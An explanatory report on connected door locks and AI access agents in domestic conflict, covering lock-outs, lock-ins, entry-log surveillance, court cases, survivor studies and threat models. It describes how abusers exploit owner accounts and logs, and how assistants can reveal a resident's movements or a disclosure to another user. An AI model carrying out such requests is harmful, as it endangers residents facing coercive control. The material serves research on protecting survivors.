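# How AI Systems That Control Doors Should Behave During Domestic Conflict

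## Background on connected doors and domestic abuse

A connected lock is a door lock that works with a phone, keypad or computer program as well as with a key. Many also work with voice assistants, and some now work with general-purpose chatbots. An access agent is an AI system that can operate locks or change who may open them. It usually follows instructions from the account owner, the person whose account manages the device and who can add or remove other users. This arrangement causes few problems until there is conflict between the people who share the home.

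Suppose a man who is away for work argues by phone with the woman he lives with, then tells the home assistant to lock the front door and delete her code. Both requests are technically routine. Frenck (2026), in *2026.4*, announced full PIN-code management in Home Assistant, a free program that acts as the hub for a home's connected devices. The feature covers locks that follow Matter, a standard many manufacturers share. The command to remove the woman's code would delete her from the lock, along with all her PINs and entry tags. Home Assistant's *Clear lock user* gives "a former houseguest" as a typical person to remove.

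The command's effect on her depends on where she is. If she is at home, she should be able to leave however the man has set the bolt, under the rule of free egress, which requires that a person inside can open the exit door without a key, code, tool or account. If the door doesn't meet that rule, she faces a lock-in. If she is at the shops without a physical key, she faces a lock-out. Wherever she is, the man can also see the record of comings and goings in this home.

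These three questions need separate answers. Suppose an assistant declines to delete her door code but mentions that she left with a suitcase at 11.40 p.m. She can still get in, but the assistant has revealed her movements.

### From the request to the bolt

When someone tells Amazon's Alexa to "lock my front door," Alexa sends a standard message, the Lock directive, to a service run by the lock's maker, according to Amazon's developer documentation. Amazon's *Understand Smart Home Security Add-ons* says that every such request carries an access token, which lets Alexa access the customer's account with that maker. The maker's cloud service relays the command to the home, often through a hub or bridge that connects the lock to the internet. A motor then moves the bolt, and the service reports the lock as locked, unlocked or jammed. The Lock directive has no payload parameters, so it has no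 field for the reason behind the request or for who is on which side of the door.

A chatbot can also control the same bolt through the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting AI models to other software. An app such as ChatGPT or Claude can use the protocol to log in to the hub and use its tools. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol* describes two built-in sets of tools. One controls only the devices that the user has exposed to voice assistants. The other, for administrators only, can read all logs and history and "perform any action", which would include deleting a lock user. A new installation offers the AI app both sets. A read-only setting is available but off by default.

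Both routes end at the mechanical override, usually a thumb-turn inside and sometimes a keyhole outside. Using it requires no one's permission, so it is the only part of the system that works the same for every person in the house.

Everywhere else, the system checks permission more than once. The cloud service or the hub checks the account. August, a lock maker, says in *What are the Different Types of Guest Access?* that its servers check that a guest is connecting during the hours the owner has allowed. The lock can also run its own check. In Pigweed's *Implement DoorLock example app*, sample code for Matter locks, a programmer wrote in a comment that the lock's software should verify the PIN before it triggers the bolt. These checks confirm that the account or code is authorized to give the command, regardless of who lives in the home.

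Voice assistants also put more checks on unlocking a door than on locking it. Amazon's *Security Requirements for Alexa Skills* requires a spoken code of at least four digits before a customer can unlock a door or disarm an alarm by voice. It lets developers extend the code to similar "security-reducing actions", but locking is not on the list. Alexa could lock many doors before it could unlock any, and Consumer Reports noted that unlocking, when it arrived, was off by default and needed a PIN every time. According to SimpliSafe's *Can I use Amazon Alexa or Google Assistant*, voice commands cannot unlock the company's lock, although arming the alarm by voice also arms the lock. These rules are sensible if the danger is a stranger giving commands from outside, but they put fewer checks on locking, which is the harmful action when an abuser shuts a woman out of her home.

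### Who holds the account

A resident is anyone who lives in the home, whether or not they have an account on its devices. Lock makers' software has no such category. August sorts people into owners and guests, and Yale, another lock maker, also lets an owner give someone a keypad code without access to the app. A resident may therefore be an owner, a guest, someone with only a keypad code, or none of these.

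| Position | Opening the door | Adding or removing people | Seeing the activity record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account owner | By app, by code, and from a distance through a bridge | Yes, including other owners | Yes |
| Invited guest | By app when nearby, or by code, within any schedule the owner sets | No | No |
| Holder of a keypad code only | By code, within any schedule the owner sets | No | No |
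| Resident with no account or code | With a physical key, or when someone else opens | No | No |

Anyone invited to use an August smart lock is a guest by default, so a spouse may well have the same role as a cleaner. Guests cannot see the guest list, so they cannot find out who else can get in. The owner can choose to be notified whenever a guest uses the lock.

Making both partners owners helps less than it seems to, because one owner can turn another back into a guest at any time, according to August's *How to Set Smart Lock Access Levels*. Google's Nest products have a single Owner, up to nine more people with full access and up to ten who can only use the door. Google's *Learn about Family Accounts and how to share access* defines the Owner as whoever created the account and added the first device. The person who set up the system therefore ends up in charge of the door, regardless of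 whose name is on the lease or deeds.

In an apartment building, a landlord or manager often holds the account, and residents are at most invited users. Zapier's *CRE:OS MCP* connects AI assistants to CRE:OS, a building-access product, and lets them grant or revoke a person's access to a group of locks using that person's email address. If one partner asks the manager to revoke the other's access, the manager could pass the request to an assistant in a sentence. The manager has no part in the quarrel, which is an advantage, but may know nothing about it.

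### Quarrels, separations and coercive control

The man's request could come from different situations. In an ordinary quarrel, two people are angry for an evening and both expect to be living there next week, so there is no good reason to change anyone's access. A separation ends the shared household, sometimes over months. At some point one person's access should stop, but it is hard to decide when, and whose word to rely on.

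Coercive control is a pattern of conduct by which one person dominates another's daily life and freedom. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control* (2026), published by Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, describes how connected devices contribute to it. eSafety stresses that coercive control is ongoing, repetitive and cumulative, never a single act, and that it can be hard to recognise early on, especially when the perpetrator uses everyday devices. It happens most often, but not only, between intimate partners. eSafety also observes that safety surveys tend to cover single incidents and so miss the pattern. An access agent that judges one command at a time has the same weakness, because "Delete her code" looks the same after an isolated argument as it does after years of intimidation.

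Technology-facilitated abuse is the use of devices, accounts or software to monitor, harass or control another person. An abuser who shares a home with the victim rarely has to break into the devices or accounts. *Are Smart Home Devices Abandoning IPV Victims?* (Alshehri and Ben Salem, 2020), a paper on intimate partner violence (IPV), says that smart home devices can give their owners "ultimate power" over the partners they live with. It concludes that abuse through a smart home is more effective and less risky for the abuser.

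This is why protection against outside intruders does so little. The man in the invented case chose the password, set up the voice code and receives the alerts, so stronger encryption or a longer PIN would only confirm more reliably that the order came from him. Ordinary security still has some value after a couple separates, when a former partner's leftover access becomes unauthorised, but that access is hard to remove. eSafety lists shared IDs, family accounts, paired keys and secondary profiles among the things that can leave someone else in control. It also cites research which found that the online portals for such devices often gave no alert when somebody tried to log in.

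Designers can't simply leave out the harmful functions of a connected lock, because the same functions are also useful, a property known as dual use. A woman whose violent husband has moved out needs to delete his code right away, from her sister's house if necessary, using the same command the man in the opening case gave. Home Assistant's *Get lock users* describes a command that lists everyone with access to a lock, without revealing their codes. She can use it to check that he no longer has access, and he could use it to discover that she has given her sister a code. She may also learn from the entry log that he came by, while he may use it to find out what time she got home.

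Home Assistant can clear every user from a lock at once, and this cannot be undone because the lock keeps no record of the people it removed. A survivor can use the command to revoke everyone's access in one step, but an abuser can use it to delete her code and those of any children or relatives, along with the lock's evidence that they ever had one. Whether the command protects or harms her depends on facts it doesn't contain: who lives there, who left and why, who is afraid of whom, and whether a court has issued a protective order restricting one person's contact with the other.

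### What an AI agent adds to a phone app

A phone app already allows most of this, but the person using it has to know which button to press, which door to choose and which user to select. An AI agent works from loose descriptions. openHAB, another free home-automation program, gives connected assistants a map of the home's rooms and devices and a search that tolerates typing errors, so nobody has to know a device's exact name. This works well for "dim the office", but "make sure she can't get in tonight" requires the agent to decide who "she" is, which doors count, whether to lock the bolt or delete the code, and when the night ends. A deleted code isn't restored in the morning, so if the agent guesses wrong, a request made in anger can keep her locked out long after that night.

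An agent can also act when no one is speaking to it. Amazon said in 2022 that Alexa started more than 30% of smart home interactions by itself, including scheduled routines. Setting up a routine in the app used to take some patience, but Alexa+, the current AI version, builds one from a spoken description. BGR's *4 Cool New Alexa+ Features You Might Be Missing Out On* gives the example of locking the front door every night, and Schlage, a lock maker, confirms that Alexa routines can also unlock doors. A routine that someone dictates in anger will keep running after the anger has passed, and the other residents may never learn that it exists. Some prompts to act depend on a guess about whether anyone is home. *Alexa Unleashes Personalized Routines, AI Storytelling for Kids and More* (2022) described a planned alert for a front door left unlocked in an empty house, with the option of having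 Alexa lock it. If the guess is wrong, someone could be inside when the door locks.

Memory changes the third question, about the record, more than the other two. Google Home has added a more detailed activity history and real-time notifications for one Yale lock, according to Engadget's *Google Home's latest feature is Gemini-powered 'Live Search' for cameras*. Until recently, someone who wanted to follow a partner's day had to scroll through such entries and watch the clips. Google's *Gemini for Home* now offers an evening summary of the day's events to people who have been at work or on a trip. Google's *Learn about Gemini for Home camera features* also describes keyword search of recorded video, and Google's Ask Home feature lets users ask about the home's status and history in conversation. Amazon has Alexa ask visitors at the front door why they have come and save their messages with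 the video. These features are useful to a traveller waiting for a parcel, but they also give a controlling partner a daily report on who came to the door and what they wanted, with almost no effort.

An assistant can also reveal what people tell it. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, reviewed 58 studies of assistants built on large language models in which people other than the user become involved. They start from the premise that designers often still build such assistants around a single user. In one problem they collected, a shared voice assistant revealed one person's sensitive disclosure when someone else later asked it a question. That is a serious failure in a home where one resident has asked about refuges. Of the 118 instances of risk that Chen and colleagues counted, 32 had a response that anyone had built or tested,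 and only six concerned households and families.

The last difference is an advantage of the agent. A button in an app does the same thing for whoever presses it, whereas an agent can ask a question, propose something milder, or refuse. Claude currently asks for permission before it uses one of Home Assistant's tools, unless the user has chosen to always allow it. But it asks the person who gave the order, and a woman whose door code is about to be deleted is not told.

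If the agent refuses to delete the woman's code, the man can still do it himself in the app in about a minute. The refusal may slow him down, but it won't stop him from locking her out. Mistakenly refusing a woman who needs her husband's code removed tonight can do more harm. If he set up the lock, she may never have opened the app and may not know how to remove the code herself.

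## Reports from victims, advocates, courts and surveys

In 2018 the *New York Times* investigated domestic abuse through smart home devices, drawing on more than 30 interviews with victims, their lawyers, shelter workers and emergency responders. In *Thermostats, Locks and Lights*, Bowles described a woman who phoned for help because the code for her digital front-door lock changed every day and she could not figure out why. Bowles does not say who was changing it. If the woman's partner was, she could get in only on days when he told her the new code. He could lock her out or let her in as he chose, and she might blame a faulty lock or her own memory.

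All the victims who spoke to the newspaper were women, many of them from wealthy areas where the devices had become popular. Domestic violence workers and lawyers who had handled their cases corroborated the accounts. Help-line staff also reported more calls over the previous 12 months from people who had lost control of connected doors, speakers, thermostats, lights and cameras. But nobody seemed to be counting such cases, and several law enforcement officials said the technology was too new for such cases to have reached them, though they suspected that the abuse was happening. Thirty interviews with people who had something to tell a reporter can establish that this kind of abuse exists, but not how many homes it affects.

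One of the women, a doctor in Silicon Valley, did not know exactly how to remove her engineer husband from the accounts, and planned to pull the smart thermostat out of the wall. Removing a smart lock is less practical because the front door still has to lock.

### The Cairns case

Ross and Catherine Cairns lived near Manchester in a house with a central control system made by ELAN. A tablet on the kitchen wall ran the alarm, lighting and heating, and a single button could turn off the lights and secure the doors. Ross was the system's administrator, while Catherine mostly used the tablet for the lights.

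They separated in 2016 and he moved out. In August 2017, while he was visiting, she told her mother in the kitchen that she no longer loved him. Soon afterwards he came downstairs and repeated the conversation to her. He later admitted that he had listened in through the system with a phone app, according to VICE. She switched off the tablet's camera function and asked an engineer to change the password, but the system logged more remote connections that October. An ELAN spokesman thought the engineer had probably changed only the security system's password and left the overriding administrator account unchanged. In the company's view, nobody seemed to have broken in.

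A court convicted him of stalking and harassment in May 2018. He overturned the stalking conviction on appeal, but the harassment conviction stood, with a three-year ban on contacting her. Leonie Tanczer, who researches gender and connected devices at University College London, told VICE that it was one of the first convictions to involve this technology.

The same system could secure the doors, but the abuse that reached court was eavesdropping, which was also hard to prove. Cairns said in his defence that he had connected only to switch lights on or off or adjust the television's volume. A connection log could not have settled this, because it records that an account connected, not why. The prosecutor said that shared internet addresses cause similar problems in harassment cases. The prosecution had Cairns's own admission, but when an abuser admits nothing, the only evidence may be a list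 of logins from an account he was entitled to use.

### Court cases from 2025 and 2026

Recent court cases in which someone used a connected lock against a partner are hard to find. The closest is *S.H.H. v. M.A.D* (2026), an unpublished decision from New Jersey's Appellate Division. In 2022 a consent order gave the wife sole possession of the family home and barred her husband, a network engineer, from entering it. Fox Rothschild's *Flying a Drone Over Your Spouse's Home and Remotely Locking Her Computer* (2026), a law firm's account of the case, describes what followed. The wife testified that the lights went on and off and the thermostat went up and down. A computer expert confirmed that someone outside the house could control the switches, thermostat, cameras and power outlets, and concluded that the husband had logged into her laptop with his own username and password. He denied it,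 then admitted under cross-examination that he had locked the laptop remotely. The trial judge issued a final restraining order for stalking and harassment, and the Appellate Division upheld it.

The order kept him out of the building, but he could still operate its devices from anywhere. Fox Rothschild does not mention a door lock, though a connected lock could easily have been one of those devices.

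Most of the recent cases involving doors involved no electronics. *Jamie McGrath Jailed for Campaign of Abuse After Ex Tells Court* (Daniel, November 2025) reports on a 22-year-old man who locked his girlfriend in her flat, broke one of her fingers and held her head down in a bath of water. A jury convicted him of falsely imprisoning her, injuring her and subjecting her to coercive control, and he received three years in prison. *Man who lived "off-grid" jailed for controlling and coercive behaviour*, from the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) for England and Wales, describes a man who abused his partner for nearly six years, in part by locking her in the caravan where they lived. In Ontario, police charged a man in October 2026 over an allegation that he locked his partner out on a balcony, according to CKXS's *Charges Laid After Partner Locked Out* (2026).

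Any of these acts can be done with a key or a latch. Prosecutors charge false imprisonment or coercive control whatever kind of lock was on the door, so cases involving connected locks are hard to count. If a man confines a woman through an app, his conviction may be counted in the same statistics as the caravan case.

Sometimes the person alleging abuse also changes the locks. In *Angela v Robert*, an English family judgment published by the National Archives, a woman evicted her partner of 16 years by changing the locks to her flat. He refused to leave, and police arrested him to prevent a breach of the peace. She said he had never laid hands on her because he could control her without doing so. The judge heard from both of them and from two of her friends before deciding what was more likely than not to have happened. An access agent asked to delete his code would have had only her account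 and no witnesses.

Several other cases show how people can lose their freedom to come and go without anyone touching a lock. Dublin People's *Suspended sentence for man who subjected his wife to coercive control* (2025) describes a woman who had moved to Ireland for an arranged marriage and had no friends there. Her husband was often away for work, but cameras inside and outside the house fed an app on his phone, and she had been told to stay indoors. In a Cambridgeshire case reported by Elworthy (2025), a man was sentenced to five years after tracking his wife with her phone, tracking devices and cameras throughout their home. When she wasn't at work, she spent most of her time in one room to avoid the cameras. Walsroder Zeitung's *Häusliche Gewalt* (2026), a German report on former partners who control connected cars, cites court papers about a woman in Sydney who did not dare go outside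 when her car alarm went off three times in the night.

The entry record raises privacy concerns, but it also affects safety, as the bolt does. A woman who knows that her husband will see each time she opens the front door, and will question her about it, may stop opening it.

Judges and juries test what witnesses tell them, so court findings are better established than most of the evidence in this field. But they are a poor guide to how often incidents happen, because so few reach court. Police in New South Wales, where coercive control is now a crime, recorded 386 incidents of it between July 2024 and September 2025. These led to 18 charges, according to The Nightly's *The warning signs of coercive control as NSW jails first offender*. Two-thirds of the incidents also involved another offence, such as stalking, which suggests that coercive control on its own is harder to bring to the authorities'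 attention.

### Interviews with advocates and survivors

The most detailed evidence on how abusers use connected devices comes from interviews. Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues interviewed 20 people in the United States between June 2022 and April 2023 for *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (2023). Three had experienced such abuse. The other 17 were advocates who supported victims through dedicated organisations, including case managers, attorneys and technology consultants. For each incident a participant could remember, the researchers asked which device the abuser used, how they used it, how the survivor noticed, and what anyone did about it.

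The participants described 39 instances, each a combination of one survivor, one device and one type of abuse. A man who watched his wife through the doorbell and also harassed her with the lights would account for two. The researchers also counted how many interviews mentioned each pattern, whether as a specific case or as something an advocate had generally noticed.

| Pattern | Interviews |
|---|---|
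| Hiding trackers in cars, bags or toys | 14 |
| Hiding cameras in the survivor's home | 13 |
| Spying through cameras, doorbells or baby monitors the survivor knows about | 11 |
| Disturbing the home with heat, light, sound or screens | 7 |
| Following movements through entry logs, alarms or appliances | 5 |
| Spying through known cameras after moving out | 4 |
| Monitoring data on televisions, routers or speakers | 3 |
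| Blocking access to devices, the internet or the home | 2 |
| Following a car through its own app | 1 |

Only two interviews mentioned blocked access, a category that covers more than doors. One abuser disconnected a survivor's devices to stop her seeking help. Another changed the Wi-Fi password. One locked the survivor out of the home by changing the code on their shared smart lock. This is the study's only case of a lock-out by connected lock, and the study reports no case of someone being locked in.

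Tracking through the home's records came up in five interviews. An abuser with access to a garage door opener or alarm system could see when the door opened or when someone turned the alarm off, and so knew when the survivor left and came back. Motion-activated lights revealed the same thing. One survivor, who lived with cameras, a connected garage door and an alarm, made the comparison with jail that appears in the paper's title. When leaving for good, this survivor turned off the alarm system's notifications so that the partner would be slower to notice. An assistant that announced the front door opening at that moment could have ruined the escape.

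Two of the three survivors described tracking of this sort, but only three of the 17 advocates did. The numbers are too small to prove anything, but they would be consistent with abuse that people live with for a long time and seldom report. The device is an ordinary part of the house and reading its log leaves no evidence to show anyone, so the tracking is harder to describe to a stranger than a hidden camera.

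The counts also need care because the table counts four advocates from one organisation separately, although they took part in a single group discussion. All four mentioned hidden trackers, hidden cameras and known cameras. Counting the group once would lower the figure for hidden trackers from 14 to 11, still well above the two for blocked access. Stephenson and colleagues warn that frequencies in such a small study may misrepresent how important a theme is.

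They also list 21 barriers that survivors and advocates face. Six make the abuse hard to identify, one affects every attempt to stop it, and the other 14 concern particular remedies: changing the devices, getting outside help, advising clients and taking legal action. Some apply directly to doors. Devices rarely show who did what, so a survivor may be certain that her partner is changing the temperature and still have no proof. An abuser who shares a device with the survivor can delete its log. Removing an abuser's access may also alert the abuser, who may retaliate. In one case the police helped a woman remove a tracker from her car, but a new one appeared days later, and she ended up with more than ten over several months.

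Another survivor stayed in the formerly shared home with the children after a separation. The doorbell was still linked to the partner's Ring account, and Amazon, which owns Ring, said that unlinking it would require the partner's password. Because the partner owned the account, she needed permission from the person she was trying to keep out.

Interviews like these are good at showing how abuse works step by step and what gets in the way of stopping it, but they cannot show how common it is. The participants were mostly white women in the Midwest who were working from memory, and the researchers found it hard to recruit people who had come across such abuse. The advocates averaged 8.7 years of experience, which gives them a wide view, but they often meet or speak by phone with a client only once and never learn how things turned out. They also hear from people who have reached a victim service,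 while someone locked out at midnight may go to her mother's house, call a locksmith and never mention the lock to an advocate.

### The web study and its two patterns for locks

A second 2023 study, *Abuse Vectors* by Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, drew its evidence of abuse from web pages. The researchers combined lists of devices, people and actions into search queries such as "spy on wife using camera", added suggestions from Google, and ran 25,000 queries in October 2021. The searches returned 70,399 different pages, and a program trained on hand-labelled examples discarded most of the irrelevant ones. The researchers then examined 320 pages by hand, starting with those returned by the most searches, and coded the 162 that concerned deliberate abuse through smart devices.

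These pages described 32 types of device. Partners were the target in about three-quarters of the pages, but roommates appeared in 16, so domestic conflict over a door isn't limited to couples. Video spying was the most common form of surveillance, appearing in 94 pages.

Abusers used locks to set off alarms, to see when someone came or went, and to restrict a person's movement in or out of the house. The researchers add that the same access lets an abuser walk in at any time, a harm that gets less attention than lock-outs. *Smart Home Technology Is Being Used Against Survivors*, an article for American survivors on DomesticShelters.org, mentions unlocking doors first in its headline summary. One page in the web study described an abuser who could change the door code, persuade the victim that she had forgotten it, and change it again the next day.

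That example closely resembles the woman's story in the *New York Times*. Another, about a man who listened to his victim through a wall-mounted iPad, closely resembles the Cairns case. It comes from two pages, one of which is also among the two pages supporting the claim that abusers change locks to restrict movement. Websites repeat striking stories, and the researchers noticed one anecdote turning up again and again. The number of pages is therefore a poor guide to the number of victims. The queries also bias the results toward spying. A search for "spy on wife" returns pages about spying, including advertisements for spy cameras and advice on catching an unfaithful spouse, while few people sell equipment for locking someone out.

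The study is better suited to listing possible methods of abuse than to weighing them. The researchers checked the list by repeating their searches on DuckDuckGo, another search engine. Among 56 relevant pages that they had not yet analysed, they found only one new method, which used smart speakers. But they accepted plausible accounts without testing the devices, and they searched only in English.

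They built four patterns from this material, using three criteria. If the device is hidden from the victim, the pattern is Covert Spying. If it isn't hidden and the abuser neither owns nor shares it, the pattern is Unauthorized Access. If he does own or share it, the pattern is Intended Use when he uses the device's main function and Repurposing when he uses a secondary one.

Stephenson and colleagues place locks in two categories, Unauthorized Access and Intended Use. The first covers a man who has moved out but can still open the door from his phone. He may well still own the account, but the researchers judge ownership of a shared device by whose home it is in, so they no longer count him as an owner. Ending his access would solve the problem if someone realises it is needed and the system carries it out properly. In one example, a man changed his doorbell password twice and his former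 partner still had access.

Intended Use covers a man who still lives in the home and uses a shared lock to keep someone out. The device works as its maker designed it to. The researchers call this potentially the most worrying and difficult pattern. The man in the opening example fits this category, but if he moved out and sent the same command from his new flat, the command would count as Unauthorized Access.

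The researchers suggest that devices might identify users who have not been in the house for some time, to help people notice leftover access. This would work well for a man who has moved out, but it would also flag a woman who has been in a refuge for six weeks and has every right to come home.

They call a function secondary if the device would still be usable without it. A lock still works without an entry log, so by their test a man who follows his wife's movements through a shared lock's log is Repurposing it, a pattern their table does not assign to locks. This matters in practice because a maker can hide or limit the log and still have a useful product, but cannot do the same with the locking function.

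### Surveys and counts by victim services

A survey could supply the missing rate of abuse involving locks, because it can reach people who never called a help line. Australia's eSafety reports that 51% of more than 4,500 adults had experienced technology-facilitated abuse at some point in their lives. That figure covers many kinds of conduct and is not broken down for locks.

In Britain, Sovacool and colleagues surveyed 1,032 householders. A sample of that size is adequate for studying common experiences but weak for rare ones. Suppose one adult in a thousand had ever been locked out through a connected lock. A random sample of 1,032 people would include one such person on average, and more than a third of such samples would include none. Even a sample of 4,500 adults would include only four or five, too few to generalize about who they were or what had happened. Yet one adult in a thousand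 would be tens of thousands of people across Britain.

The wording of survey questions matters as much as the sample size. Someone whose door code stopped working after an argument may call it a row, a fault or a break-up, and is unlikely to report it under "online abuse" unless the questions mention doors. Rates among all adults are also hard to interpret because they include people without connected locks. Such a rate would rise as more homes installed the locks, even if abusers behaved no differently.

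Victim services count the people who come to them. VICE reported that by January 2019 the British charity Refuge had documented more than 2,500 people who sought its support and reported technology-facilitated abuse. That figure is almost eight years old, and it too covers all technology. Such counts also depend on what caseworkers ask. Tanczer told VICE that the standard British risk checklist had one question that referred indirectly to technology, which a victim could pass over if the caseworker didn't prompt her. A service that trains its staff to ask about technology will record more cases even if abuse hasn't increased.

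None of these figures is for locks alone. The closest is the interview study's row for blocked access, where the total of two covers a changed door code, a Wi-Fi password and some disconnected devices.

### Frequency and severity

Most of the abuse reported in interviews and on the web is surveillance. Lock-outs through connected locks are rarely reported, and lock-ins hardly ever. Some of this gap probably reflects a real difference in how often each happens, since cameras and trackers are cheap and useful to an abuser every day, whereas a lock-out is a single act. But a victim notices a lock-out as soon as she reaches the door, while hidden surveillance is more likely to go undetected, so a complete count could well show a wider gap.

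Other biases have the opposite effect, making lock-outs and confinement seem rarer than they are. A victim of a lock-out may know that the door won't open but not that someone caused it, like the woman whose code changed daily. Courts record confinement under offences that don't specify the type of lock. Researchers who recruit through victim services, or search the web for spying, will hear mostly about spying. Abusers probably do watch doors more often than they lock them against someone, but nobody yet knows whether the ratio is three to one or a hundred to one.

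How severe a lock-out or lock-in could be doesn't depend on that ratio. A woman locked out on a winter night without her phone, or locked in with a violent man, may be in danger within minutes, and it may be impossible to correct the mistake later. In the criminal cases, confinement occurs alongside serious violence. In Scotland, a man who dictated which rooms his wife could enter and restricted her internet access later tried to murder her, according to *Domestic abuser jailed for attempted murder of estranged wife*, from the Scottish prosecution service (COPFS). In New South Wales, an official review team found that coercive and controlling behaviour came before 97% of domestic homicides by intimate partners, The Nightly reported.

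That percentage describes only relationships that ended in a killing, so it does not mean that most coercive control ends in one, and it is not specific to locks. But it does mean that an access agent cannot assume a request is harmless just because nobody has been hurt yet.

Surveillance through a door can be as serious as control of its bolt. In one of the interviews, an abuser learned from a smart speaker when the survivor would be at the grocery store, and confronted the survivor there. An entry log could give him the same opportunity every day, and could alert him within seconds when she left for good. The frequency of surveillance is a reason to protect the log first, but the bolt also needs strong protection because one wrong action may be enough to cause serious harm.

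All this evidence also involves people operating the devices by hand. The web searches date from 2021 and the interviews ended in April 2023, before assistants could summarise a day's comings and goings on request. Using a door's devices to track someone may now be more common than it was in the interviews, where it came up in five of 20.

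## Inspections of devices and studies of shared homes

Survivors' accounts show what abusers have already done with connected devices. Researchers have also started from the devices and asked what a controlling partner could do with them. Some analysed designs on paper, some tested products in a laboratory, and others asked people who share a home which of them decides how the devices work.

### A threat model for a smart lock

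A threat model is a structured description of who might attack a system, how, and what its designers could do in response. Designers usually imagine the attacker as a stranger or a dishonest employee. In *Threat Modeling Intimate Partner Violence*, Slupska and Tanczer (2021) instead considered a partner who is already logged in and needs no skill beyond using the app. Their analysis follows four questions that security specialist Adam Shostack set out for technology designers.

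Slupska and Tanczer first ask "What are you building?" and answer by describing an imaginary lock, loosely based on an August model, with a knob that fits over the inside of an ordinary deadbolt. People can turn the knob by hand, press a button in the phone app, or let the door unlock when their phone comes within Bluetooth range. The app and the company's servers record who locked or unlocked the door. Users are either Owners or Guests, with much the same powers as Owners and Guests of August locks, and the first person to use the lock becomes an Owner. An Owner can remove someone without logging in to that person's account.

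Each of these choices has an innocent reason. Someone has to be the first user, a cleaner doesn't need to read the log, and a landlady should be able to remove a lodger's access without his help if she has lost touch with him. In a couple's home, though, the same choices let one partner watch and exclude the other, who can do neither. Slupska and Tanczer cite research showing that men are more likely to set up and maintain smart home technology, so the split between Owner and Guest may reinforce an existing inequality.

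For the second question, what can go wrong, they list five routes a partner could take. None requires technical expertise.

| Route | What the partner does |
|---|---|
| Ownership | Uses an Owner account to remove someone or follow their movements |
| The other person's phone | Takes the phone and uses it near the door |
| The other person's account | Guesses the password, or forces them to reveal it, and logs in elsewhere |
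| The lock itself | Damages it or cuts the power, which can sometimes stop residents from getting in or locking up |
| The wider system | Uses functions that a badly designed device opens to anyone on the home Wi-Fi |

These routes lead to eight forms of abuse. The obvious ones are shutting someone out, getting in after being shut out, and monitoring. An abusive partner can also expose personal information or enter unnoticed under another resident's name. He can unlock the door just before the victim gets home, so that she thinks the lock is faulty or that she never locked it. If he tries the door with a phone that no longer opens it, the alert she receives may frighten her even though the door stays locked. He can also claim to have access that he doesn't have. A reliable list of who can open the door would let her check that claim, though no change to the bolt would prevent him from making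 it.

The third question is what to do about these problems, and Slupska and Tanczer offer 19 countermeasures. One would require every user to approve fundamental changes to a shared device, which could stop the man in the opening example from deleting the woman's code by himself. Another would let the company remove an Owner in exceptional circumstances, such as a court order. They also propose a log that nobody can alter, and a notice to the other users whenever someone reads it. After a separation, a survivor could start again with a simple factory reset. The reset would be hard to trigger from outside the home's network and would send a last message to all users in case someone had misused it.

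Most of these measures could also help an abuser. If everyone has to approve a change, a violent husband who has moved out can veto his own removal. The message after a factory reset would tell him that his wife had reset the lock. Slupska and Tanczer acknowledge that abusers may exploit their proposals, and they warn that removing an abuser can provoke violence even when the survivor is the Owner. They do not think a lock can be made abuse-proof, so they aim for a design that is easier for people experiencing abuse to use and harder for abusers to use. They are also wary of letting the manufacturer decide. They write that a company has neither the experience nor the authority to arbitrate when both partners allege abuse, though it still needs a procedure for such disputes.

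The last question is "Did you do a decent job?", and they answer it modestly. They built the model from qualitative studies of survivors and support organisations, but would have preferred detailed statistics. They also left out voice control and the lock's connections to other products, such as speakers. This omission matters more now than it did in 2021, because an access agent works through those connections.

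### The same exercise for a smart speaker

A smart speaker gives some of the account owner's powers to anyone within earshot. In *Threat Me Right*, Turk, Talas and Hutchings (2025) analysed one using a checklist they call HARMS, which stands for harassment, access and infiltration, restrictions, manipulation and tampering, and surveillance. Each heading has questions for designers, such as whether one user can restrict what another can do.

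The speaker they describe carries out spoken commands through its primary user's account, so a person standing next to it can send messages or make purchases as that user. That person may also be able to operate connected devices for which they have no account. This can help a resident who has never had an account. She could use the speaker to lock the door against someone outside, though she might not know the code to unlock it.

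The person who sets up the speaker has more lasting advantages. Turk and colleagues point out that he could register the other adults as children and impose parental controls on them. He could delete a partner's alarms or change her calendar so that she misses appointments and believes she is disorganised. He could create routines that change things around the home without her knowing why. The speaker's history would show him what she had asked it, and on many models a "drop-in" call would let him listen to the room without anyone answering.

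Turk and colleagues also analysed the speaker with STRIDE, an older Microsoft checklist covering spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and escalation of privilege. HARMS was better for identifying abusive messages read aloud, and STRIDE for identifying physical interference, such as disconnecting the mute button. In their comparison, only one of the five HARMS headings, harassment, has no counterpart in STRIDE. HARMS may still help, because a designer is more likely to think of a wife at the front door when reading "restricting another user" than when reading "denial of service". But the same researchers did both analyses, so it is unclear whether other designers would find more problems with HARMS.

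The checklist also has a limit when applied to doors. One of its questions is whether legitimate users can have their access removed. Any useful lock must allow this, since survivors also need to remove people's access. The question therefore identifies removal as dangerous but doesn't help distinguish a survivor's request from an abuser's.

An earlier study, Parkin, Patel and colleagues' *Usability analysis of shared device ecosystem security* (2019), examined Google Home and Amazon Alexa with survivors in mind. Slupska and Tanczer report its finding that a lack of security and privacy prompts can harm survivors. Designers usually consider it a success when a device works without interrupting anyone, but a speaker that gives no prompts about which accounts are connected to it may be easy to talk to and very hard for a survivor to check. Both assistants have changed a great deal since 2019,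 so the particular screens the study examined are mostly of historical interest, but survivors still need to know who else is connected.

### How needs change over the course of abuse

A smart home feature that protects a woman at one time may endanger her a few months later. Alshehri and Ben Salem therefore divide abuse through smart homes into four phases from the victim's perspective: acquiring the devices, recognising the abuse, acting on it, and living apart. Earlier research began with the period when the abuser already had physical control. Alshehri and Ben Salem start with the purchase because whoever configures a device gets more control over it than the other people in the home.

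Alshehri and Ben Salem cite Geeng and Roesner's *Who's In Control?* (2019), a study of smart homes with several users, as evidence that the imbalance between users begins during setup. One remedy is a setup process that asks whether anyone else lives in the home and then involves them. This depends on an honest answer, and the person installing the device can lie about living alone. Safety labels, like nutrition labels on food, would inform people before they buy, but Alshehri and Ben Salem note that an abuser might avoid products with safety features.

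In the second phase the victim may not realise that a device is involved. Catherine Cairns did not realise it when her husband overheard her in the kitchen. A device could help by making a sound when someone connects remotely. In the third phase the victim may be collecting evidence and arranging to leave, and she needs to hide both. By the fourth phase she needs her former partner to lose access immediately and permanently.

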